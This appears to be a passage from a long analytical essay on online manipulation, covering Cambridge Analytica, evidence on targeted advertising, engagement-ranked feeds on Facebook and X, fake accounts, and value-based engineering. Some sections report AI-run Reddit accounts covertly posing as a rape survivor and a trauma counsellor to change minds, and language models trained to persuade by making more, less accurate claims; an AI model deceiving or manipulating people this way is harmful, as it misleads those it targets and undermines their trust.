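For extraversion, where *r* was 0.40, this comes to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A campaign that wrote one advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts would therefore send the wrong one to more than a third of people.

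Kogan's method was similar. He trained a model on the test answers and likes of the app's users, then applied it to their friends' likes. He generally trusted a score only if the person had liked at least ten pages. He then matched the scores to American voter records that SCL had supplied. Cambridge Analytica combined the results with the voting histories and consumer data it already held. It also predicted other traits, such as which party each person favoured, and looked for clusters of similar people to target.

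The ICO reconstructed this process from the seized material and found little unusual in it. The company mostly used free, well-known software and tried out standard models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with the people whose data had been used to build them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff doubted the results and worried about the company leaders' public claims. The company advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. Someone who appeared in all the main files the ICO listed for September 2015 would have had just over 4,100 data points, only ten of them from the personality data.

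### What targeted advertising achieves

The best-known evidence that personality targeting works comes from three Facebook advertising experiments that Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues published in 2017. The experiments reached more than 3.5 million people. In one of them, a beauty retailer ran one set of advertisements designed for extraverts and another for introverts. Users who saw the version that suited their presumed personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy something. But only 390 of the 3.1 million users bought anything. If about equal numbers saw matching and mismatched versions, matching led to roughly five extra purchases per 100,000 people. The experiments didn't use harvested profiles. Matz and her colleagues used Facebook's ordinary advertising tools to reach people who had liked a page typical of extraverts or introverts, so an advertiser could have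 done the same without Kogan's app.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Matz and colleagues had not randomised who saw which advertisement. Facebook's software learns what kind of person responds to an advertisement and shows it to more people like that. Two versions can therefore reach different people even when the advertiser chooses the same audience for both, and the difference in sales may come from who saw each version rather than from matching the advertisement to their personality. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. The objection makes the size of the effect uncertain but gives little reason to think the effect is zero.

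It is probably easier to persuade people to buy cosmetics than to vote for a candidate. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman examined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns, including nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Most of the experiments tested personal contact or mail, so the estimate is less informative about online advertising.

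Kalla and Broockman also found exceptions. Persuasion seemed to work when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters, which is close to the service Cambridge Analytica was selling. It also worked in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels. The Brexit referendum was more like a ballot measure than a general election, so the estimate of zero does not automatically apply to it.

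In 2025, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues reported better evidence about social networks, from an experiment during the 2020 presidential election. For six weeks before the vote, Facebook's parent company removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users. The study covered about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. The researchers detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately. Because most presidential advertisements went to a party's own supporters, the separate results suggest that the lack of an overall effect was not due to the two parties' advertisements cancelling each other out.

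Even where targeting works, detailed profiles may not add much. Ben Tappin and colleagues found in 2023 that messages chosen to suit the recipient could be about 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives tested, although this advantage appeared mainly on one of two policy issues. Using more than one characteristic of the recipient brought no further gain. If that holds generally, a campaign that knows a voter's age or party would gain little from thousands of other data points.

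### Persuasion by language models

Cambridge Analytica aimed its advertisements at clusters of voters. A language model can write a separate message to each voter, or hold a conversation with each one, at very little cost.

Experiments disagree about how much personalisation adds to persuasion. In a 2024 study, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages written by GPT-4 on 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Francesco Salvi and colleagues got a more worrying result in 2025 from 900 people who debated online with either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponents, such as their age, education and politics, the odds that they ended up agreeing with it more were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it did about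 as well as the humans. The sample was small, though, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 per cent.

A much larger study by Hackenburg and another team, published in *Science* in December 2025, suggests that personalisation is less important. Almost 77,000 British participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and instructing it well by as much as 27 per cent. Both worked mainly by getting the model to make more factual claims, but also made those claims less accurate. The most persuasive arrangement moved opinion by almost 16 points.

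Choices between candidates seem harder to shift, at least in the United States. In a study published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in conversations with voters before elections. In 2024, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier tests. One that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

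The participants in these experiments had agreed to read a message or have a conversation, while a real campaign has to win people's attention first. The figures therefore probably overstate what the same models would achieve in an election, though newer models may be more persuasive. They are weak evidence about the 2016 campaigns, which had no such tools, but they suggest that a persuader gains more from a long conversation full of claims than from a personality profile.

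### The two votes

The evidence is largely against the claim about Brexit. *The Observer* alleged in 2017 that Cambridge Analytica had worked for Leave.EU, one of the groups campaigning to leave the European Union, and people at both organisations had said the same. After reviewing the seized material, the ICO concluded that the company had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party, whose membership it seems to have analysed. In the ICO's view, nobody could have used Kogan's data in the referendum, because the data he shared with the company were about American voters. The ICO did find signs that SCL and Kogan's firm had intended to target British voters in the same way in 2014, but they apparently never did.

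Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) fairly objected that the press had treated the ICO's letter as clearing the Leave campaigns, when it was a reply of limited scope to a parliamentary committee. Vote Leave, the official campaign, had paid the ICO a £40,000 penalty, and it did target voters on Facebook. It gave personal data to AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had also worked for SCL. AggregateIQ used the data to create "lookalike audiences", which are groups of users whom Facebook's software identifies as similar to the people on a list. But this was a standard Facebook product, and the ICO had found no evidence that Cambridge Analytica shared personal data with AggregateIQ.

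In the United States, Cambridge Analytica worked for Trump's campaign, and some personality targeting probably took place during the election. According to the SEC, some of Facebook's political advertising staff knew between August and November 2016 that Cambridge Analytica was naming audiences after personality traits for certain clients, including a political action committee. In 2018 the ICO stated that Cambridge Analytica had used some of the harvested data to target voters during the presidential campaign. In its closing letter, the ICO still suspected this but could not establish whether any specific data from Kogan had been used in any specific part of a campaign.

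Nobody has measured the effect of those advertisements, and the general evidence cannot rule out that they mattered. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, by a combined 77,744 votes out of about 13.9 million. Hillary Clinton would have won if about 39,000 of his voters in the right places had chosen her instead. That is 0.28 per cent of the voters in those states, a smaller effect than persuasion experiments can usually detect. However, almost anything else in the campaign could also have moved that many people, so the narrow margin is not evidence that targeted advertising decided the result. The Brexit margin was about 1.27 million votes, so reversing it would have taken roughly 635,000 switches, or 1.9 per cent of voters.

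Spiekermann may also have had other kinds of manipulation in mind, such as the fake accounts that Russia ran during the American campaign. In a 2023 paper, Gregory Eady and colleagues studied exposure to those accounts on Twitter. They found that a small group of users, many of them already strong Republicans, accounted for most of the exposure, and that exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. Their study did not cover Facebook.

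Spiekermann describes the decisions themselves as manipulated, but there is no good evidence that targeting on social networks determined either result. For Brexit, the ICO's findings also contradict the most familiar version of the story. The claim is probably true of the American election if "manipulated" means only that a campaign secretly used people's data to try to influence them. Spiekermann and Winkler had been more careful in 2020, when they cited Cambridge Analytica as a case of how social networks "can" undermine democracy through intrusive manipulation. An argument about design does not depend on the election results. Facebook's defaults let an app collect data from tens of millions of people who had never agreed to it, which was a serious wrong whether or not the advertisements worked.

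## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Most of what people see on a social network is unpaid, unlike Cambridge Analytica's advertisements, and a ranking program decides its order. Large networks mostly use engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, react, comment or share. The network's owner can use this program to steer members, and outsiders who understand it can push their own posts to the top. Researchers know more about ranking than about personality targeting because of leaked documents, published code and some very large experiments.

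### How a feed is scored

A ranking program first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and often some from strangers. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

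$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

The probabilities come from data, but the company chooses the weights, and a small change in the weights can reorder a feed. As an example with invented figures, suppose two new posts could appear at the top of someone's feed, one with photographs of a school garden and the other attacking a plan to close a road to cars.

| | School garden | Road closure |
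|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of an angry reaction | 0% | 6% |
| Score if a like counts 1, a comment 2 and an angry reaction 1 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Score if a comment counts 15 instead | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Score if an angry reaction counts 5 instead | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The post about the garden ranks first under the first set of weights. The post about the road closure overtakes it if a comment counts for more than three likes, or an angry reaction for more than one and a half. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants more quarrels about traffic. The formula has no term for a post's topic or for whether its comments are friendly.

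In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its default feed, including the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, describes a program that gathers a few thousand posts, makes about sixty predictions for each one and shows 35. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. After adding up the weighted predictions, the program makes further adjustments, such as cutting the scores of strangers' posts by a quarter and reducing a second post by the same author to 62.5 per cent of its score.

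JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also rare. If a user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the report term lowers the post's score by about 0.023, which is about what a 5 per cent chance of a like adds. Mass reporting therefore doesn't subtract a fixed amount for each report, though it could still affect moderation or the model's later training.

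The weights also change often. In Twitter's 2023 release, a retweet counted twice as much as a like, and a reply that the author answered counted 75 times as much as a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest release by a user named Mick, reports that by early December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Outsiders can't fully check where the probabilities come from, because X has not released the training data or the final version of the AI model it uses, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*.

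### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented change of weights is the one Facebook announced in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg said the company would help people interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively consuming videos and news, which research had linked to poorer well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave many internal documents to the press and American authorities. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used them to describe a second, less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

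Facebook measured meaningful interaction in points. A like was worth 1, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Such a points system can't distinguish a long insult from a long message of sympathy. KEYT reports that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and used the answers to adjust the weights on relationships. Respondents cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the type of interaction.

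The change partly worked. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Material from close connections was also more trustworthy and meaningful to users. But many users told Facebook's data scientists that summer that their feeds had got worse. Company researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares had amplified angry voices, because misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

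Publishers and political parties soon noticed which posts the change favoured. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was doing best, citing a post about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

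None of this measures how much the new weights increased anger on Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so it had a commercial reason to complain, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Facebook's tests of "downstream MSI" are better evidence. This component raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment. In early tests, weakening the component for posts on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. According to an internal memo by Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider version but not to launch it if it substantially reduced engagement.

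Facebook introduced reaction emojis, including the angry one, because people were talking to each other less. It made each reaction worth five likes on the theory that reactions showed a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news, Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’* reports. By September 2020 reactions were worth between 0 and 2 points, according to the leaked documents summarised in *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and engagement didn't fall, as *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* notes.

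Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, and that divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the company's researchers had claimed only that the change worsened what people saw on Facebook.

The 2018 change is awkward for advocates of ethics by design, because Facebook started with a named value, asked users about it and turned it into a measurable target. But it chose a poor measure of that value and kept much of the measure after its own staff reported the damage. A design method would have to prevent both mistakes.

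### What the operator can do

The best evidence that Facebook can influence what its members do comes from two experiments on users who did not know they were taking part. Robert Bond and colleagues published the first in 2012. On 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections, about 60 million adult users saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote. It had an "I Voted" button, a link to polling places and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. Another 611,000 users saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

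The researchers matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message, while the message without pictures had no detectable effect. The researchers estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them from friends of people who had seen the message.

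The message favoured no party, but in 2014 the law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that a network could show such a prompt only to people it expected to support one candidate, and that people outside the company might not find out. The 340,000 extra votes were spread across the country, but they were more than four times Trump's combined margin in the three states that decided the 2016 election. An effect too small for any user to notice could therefore matter in a close race if an operator targeted it well.

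The second experiment did change the ranking. For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics altered the feeds of 689,003 people. Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. One group saw fewer positive posts from friends, another saw fewer negative ones, and control groups lost the same share of posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts.

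People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ), and were detectable only because the sample was so large. Word counts are a crude measure of mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word, and people may match the tone of their feed without feeling any different. The results, published in 2014, are good evidence that a feed can affect what people write, but weaker evidence that it affects how they feel.

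The paper caused an uproar over consent. Kramer and colleagues had written that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's data policy on joining. But the journalist Kashmir Hill found that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where the academics worked or had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The journal, *PNAS*, then published an expression of concern that the data collection may not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out. It also acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules for research on people.

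Michelle Meyer, a specialist in law and bioethics, defended the study by arguing that companies constantly change their feeds for everyone without asking, and that people object only when a company tests a change on some users and publishes the result. She was right that this is inconsistent, and the backlash may have taught companies to keep such tests private. But this doesn't show that consent was unnecessary, since people could equally object to the untested changes.

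Operators can also use this power outside experiments. In February 2023 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Twitter engineers had multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. Musk, who had bought the company four months earlier, denied reports that his posts had an abnormal boost.

### False accounts and bought engagement

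An outsider can't change the weights but can fake the behaviour a network uses to make its predictions. In 2019 researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga spent €300 with companies that sell engagement, and received 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of the purchased engagement was still online. Opening fake accounts is also cheap. In December 2025 researchers at the University of Cambridge reported that verifying one by text message cost an average of 26 US cents with an American number and 10 cents with a British one.

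The most serious case of covert accounts was in Myanmar. From August 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. *The New York Times* reported a year later that as many as 700 military personnel had secretly run Facebook pages, some ostensibly about pop stars and beauty queens, to spread false stories and hatred of Muslims. In August 2018 Facebook removed accounts and pages with almost 12 million followers, including the army chief's. United Nations investigators called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, and the company accepted that it had not done enough.

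No one can say how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook, because the army had its own motives and means. The attacks also began before Facebook changed its ranking weights in 2018, although it had already been ranking posts by predicted engagement for years. Part of the failure had little to do with ranking. Reuters reported that in early 2015, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

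Facebook estimated that Russia's operation in the 2016 American election may have put posts in the feeds of 126 million people over two years. The posts came from the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran false American accounts. But most people see thousands of other posts in two years. Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people and found no meaningful link between exposure to the Russian accounts on Twitter and changes in attitudes. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds held about four posts a day from those accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. The sample was too small to rule out a small effect, and the agency also used Facebook to organise real demonstrations.

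Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the second round. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been in single figures in most polls and declared no campaign spending, had won the first round on 24 November with 23 per cent. Declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before that vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been almost silent until then. One user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu.

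The documents gave reasons to suspect Russia but little proof. The Romanian news site Snoop then reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The coordinated activity seems real, but nobody has established how many of his 2.1 million voters it won over. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. It also warned that it is hard to prove how online campaigning affected voters.

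Language models remove the need to employ people to write all the posts. In an experiment revealed in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to argue with members of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over four months, some while posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that they succeeded three to six times as often as human commenters. The researchers decided not to publish after protests about consent much like those over Kramer's study, so nobody has properly checked the figure. It also may not apply elsewhere, because people on that forum have asked to hear opposing arguments.

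There is less evidence from real influence operations. In 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues reported that a Russian-linked propaganda site more than doubled its output after it began using OpenAI's models in 2023, and that readers found its articles just as persuasive as before. In 2026, 22 researchers warned in *Science* that "swarms" of AI accounts could coordinate, adapt to what works and create a false impression of public agreement. No study has yet measured such a swarm's effect on an election.

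Networks are responding partly through the ranking formula. According to Mick, X labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and its code can exclude predicted replies from the score of a post labelled as reply bait, though Mick could not confirm that this setting was on. Other labels target spam replies and text that looks machine-written. These measures protect users only as long as the software can recognise the accounts and posts they target.

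### Does the ranking itself change users?

People choose whom to follow, so extra anger in a ranked feed may come from those choices rather than from the ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users, whose browsers collected the first ten posts in their ranked feeds without displaying them. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order without knowing which feed they came from.

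Posts in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political posts. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. Participants liked the ranked feed very slightly better overall, but they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed, which counts against the defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want.

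Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the posts each user said they valued, but this approach had its own drawback. The feed contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had already picked half of them, so a network with more posts might do better.

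A newer audit points to the same conflict between engagement and preference. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with posts in their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to get into the ranked feed than posts that matched them, because people engage more with what they disagree with. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that Democrats got more of these clashing posts, for reasons that remain unclear.

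Audits like these establish what the ranking shows people and, at most, how they react to each post. To find out whether the ranking changes users' politics, researchers have to alter feeds for weeks. Academics ran the largest such studies with Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the ranked one. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

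People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the sites. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends, but they also saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility to the other party didn't change detectably. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), two companion experiments on Facebook found that neither reducing posts from politically like-minded sources nor removing reshared posts made people's opinions less polarised.

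In September 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that the experiment had not tested Facebook's normal ranked feed. Facebook had introduced 63 emergency changes around the election to hold back false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data, Bagchi and colleagues found that misinformation's share of what users viewed fell by at least 24 per cent during that period. Readers might therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking protected people from untrustworthy material. Guess and colleagues replied that they had tested the feed as it was at the time, and had noted in their paper that the results might differ under another algorithm.

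Both sides seem right about their main point. The objection seriously weakens any general claim about ranking and misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the two feeds still differed greatly in other ways. But if the emergency changes made the ranked feed unusually mild, switching it off would have had less effect than in an ordinary month.

### The experiment on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did not need Meta's or X's cooperation because they used a setting that X offered all its users. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the participants had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching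 the ranking on and off separately.

Switching on the ranked feed moved people's opinions to the right. The results below compare people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one with people who stayed on the chronological feed.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
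| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

These effects are fairly large for seven weeks, though the estimates are imprecise. The true difference on Zelensky, for instance, could plausibly be from 2 to 13 percentage points. The results seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly shifted. Neither party allegiance nor hostility towards the other party changed.

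Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, and the estimate for overall political attitudes is precise enough to rule out an equally large shift back to the left. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts from conservative accounts and political activists than the chronological feed, and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to it started following conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. After people had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

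The explanation is plausible but unproven. People had chosen their original feeds, and those who take the trouble to select a chronological one may react differently to ranking. Weighting the groups to match in age, education and similar traits didn't change the result, but those data wouldn't capture a trait such as a desire for control.

X's ranked feed was already amplifying right-leaning political content before Musk bought the company, according to 2022 research cited in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). The company may have chosen this tilt, or its formula may treat both sides alike but pick up stronger engagement with conservative posts. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Only the first would be deliberate manipulation, though the difference may not matter much to someone whose opinions have shifted.

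### Why the findings differ

The results conflict less than they first appear to. Guess and colleagues switched off ranking for people who had used it for years and found no effect, and Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they switched it off on X. If ranking influences people mainly through the accounts they start to follow, an experiment that switches it off will miss that influence, because people keep following those accounts.

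The studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after reading a post, feelings that may fade within the hour, whereas the experiments that lasted for weeks measured settled attitudes. Neither the Meta study nor the one on X found a change in hostility between parties. Opinions about a current war or criminal case seem easier to shift. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that partisan hostility did change when researchers deliberately re-ranked a feed.

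Networks differ and change over time. Facebook reduced the visibility of political news in 2021 (*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, 2026), so an experiment there today would not test the feed of 2020. Even the effect on engagement may vary. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch from a ranked to a chronological feed month by month, and engagement rose in about a third of the months.

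None of these experiments could detect how engagement ranking changes what people post. They changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else, including the parties, newspapers and activists who write the posts, carried on as before. A chronological feed still contains posts that people wrote to succeed under engagement ranking. If a Polish party turned negative because of Facebook's weights, both groups in an experiment would see its attacks, and comparing them would not reveal the harm. To measure that, researchers would need to change the ranking for a whole country or region and leave a similar one alone, which only the company or a government could arrange.

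## How value-based engineering turns values into requirements

Most of the work in value-based engineering goes into turning what people care about into something engineers can build and test. Facebook got this step wrong when it assigned points for meaningful interaction.

According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, IEEE 7000 divides this work into five processes. A team describes the planned system and its setting, collects and ranks values, writes requirements, designs against the risks to those requirements, and keeps open records throughout. A company can use the standard for new systems or changes to existing ones. The standard does not prescribe what is ethical, cannot guarantee an ethical system, and offers no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness. IEEE still lists the 2021 edition as active. The articles on VBE and Spiekermann's 2023 handbook add the philosophy and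 much of the practical detail.

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies VBE or IEEE 7000 to a risk tool or to a social network's feed. Published cases include a telemedicine start-up, a location-tracking app for a fashion shop, and Yoma, a UNICEF platform. The closest text on social networks is an opinion piece, Social Europe's *Value-based engineering v the Silicon Valley zeitgeist*, which urges European start-ups to define their missions more carefully. The two worked examples below are therefore illustrations and use invented figures.

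### The system and the people it affects

The team begins with a "concept of operations", a broad outline of what the system is for, who will use it, what data it will handle and which other systems it will connect to. The team then studies the setting, if possible by going there, and imagines what would happen if the system became very widely used. Spiekermann and Winkler show why the setting matters with the example of a household robot that always tells the truth. If the household is hiding a dissident from an oppressive regime, the robot will give the dissident away when the police come. Designers who don't know the setting can't know that honesty, a good rule for most homes, would be disastrous in this one.

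For a risk tool, the outline would have to cover who sees the score, at what point in a case, and for which decisions. COMPAS's developers intended it for corrections departments, so its use at sentencing would need a new description. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that organisations keep recording the setting after release, because people use systems in ways nobody planned.

Most systems also depend on outside services, and under VBE the organisation is responsible for those too. Spiekermann (2023), in *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, describes a case fairly similar to a risk tool. A university wanted to automate the reading of applicants' motivation letters, so it sent a year's worth to an outside AI service, which returned scores for motivation and personality. The student leading the project knew almost nothing about how the service worked, except that its training data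 came from Twitter. Spiekermann thought the scores were probably noise, and to her knowledge the university has dropped the idea. Under the first of her ten principles, an organisation avoids outside services that it can neither inspect nor control. A court that followed this principle could not use COMPAS while its weights are secret.

The standard is harder to apply to a generic product, such as a computer chip, whose makers don't know where it will be used. Risk tools have part of this problem, because their developers know the purpose but not always the country or the type of defendant. The Oxford researchers who built OxRec from Swedish prison records could hardly have consulted the Dutch probation clients who later received scores, so the Dutch probation service would have needed its own analysis.

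The team then lists the stakeholders. The direct stakeholders of a risk tool are the judges and probation officers who use it, while defendants, their families and victims of crime are mostly indirect stakeholders. Members and advertisers are direct stakeholders of a feed, but a rumour on it can also harm someone who has no account. The telemedicine team named 20 kinds of stakeholder, including young doctors who had not yet earned the reputation they needed to be recommended.

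Spiekermann and Winkler want the representatives of these groups to include critics of the project, such as campaigning organisations. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they say everyone should take part as an equal and be free to question any claim. They also recommend adding people from each region where the company launches the system. For Facebook, this would have meant consulting people in Myanmar, including Rohingya.

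A specialist whom the standard calls a Value Lead guides the process. Value Leads need to know moral philosophy and understand engineering, but they share responsibility for ethics with managers and developers. In 2022 Spiekermann and Winkler wrote that the organisation must also meet certain conditions, including enough time and money and real commitment from its leaders. The standard's own introduction presents such policies only as making the process easier to apply.

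### Three questions

With the outline in front of them, the team and the stakeholders answer three questions, each from a different school of moral philosophy:

- **Utilitarianism** judges actions by their consequences. What good and bad effects would the system have on human, social, economic and other values if people used it on a large scale?
- **Virtue ethics** is about character. How would the system change the character of the people it affects in the long run?
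- **Duty ethics** is about principles that people should keep whatever the consequences. Which values that the system touches do team members think so important that they want society to preserve them?

The standard encourages a fourth question where the local culture has its own philosophical or spiritual tradition. Spiekermann keeps the other three in this order because it starts with the widest view of a system's effects and ends with the principles that deserve particular care.

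The questions would bring up different points about a risk tool. The question about consequences would bring up early release for some harmless people and detention for others. The question about character might prompt someone to ask what happens to probation officers who learn in training to distrust their own judgement. Under duty ethics, a stakeholder might insist that nobody should lose their liberty because a parent once went to prison, which would count against an item in the COMPAS questionnaire.

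For a social network's feed, the consequences include more contact with friends and more quarrels with strangers. The question about character applies to people who write posts as well as to readers, since political parties may learn that attacks reach more people. A team member might also feel a duty never to influence people in ways the company would have to hide from them. These answers are easy to give in hindsight, but a team working before release might have missed them.

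### Core values and Scheler's layers

The three questions produce far too much material to use directly. In the telemedicine case they yielded 467 possible effects on values, so the Value Lead spent several days sorting them. For instance, patients' remarks about controlling their health data, keeping it secure and staying anonymous all belonged under privacy.

Privacy is then a core value, a central good that people want for its own sake, and the more specific concerns are its value qualities. One way to find the core values is to count how often each value comes up, as Spiekermann and Winkler did for the telemedicine company. But they warn that a count can hide an essential value that only a few people mentioned, so they tell the Value Lead to trust his or her own judgement and then check the result with the stakeholders. This gives the Value Lead considerable influence, because how he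 or she sorts the material affects what the leaders later see.

The vocabulary comes from the German philosopher Max Scheler, who wrote in the early twentieth century. VBE separates three layers of value and the thing that carries them:

| | Meaning | Security | Shop app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core value | A central good at stake in the system | Security | Helpfulness |
| Value quality | A concrete way the core value shows itself or is undermined | Confidentiality | Quick access to sales staff |
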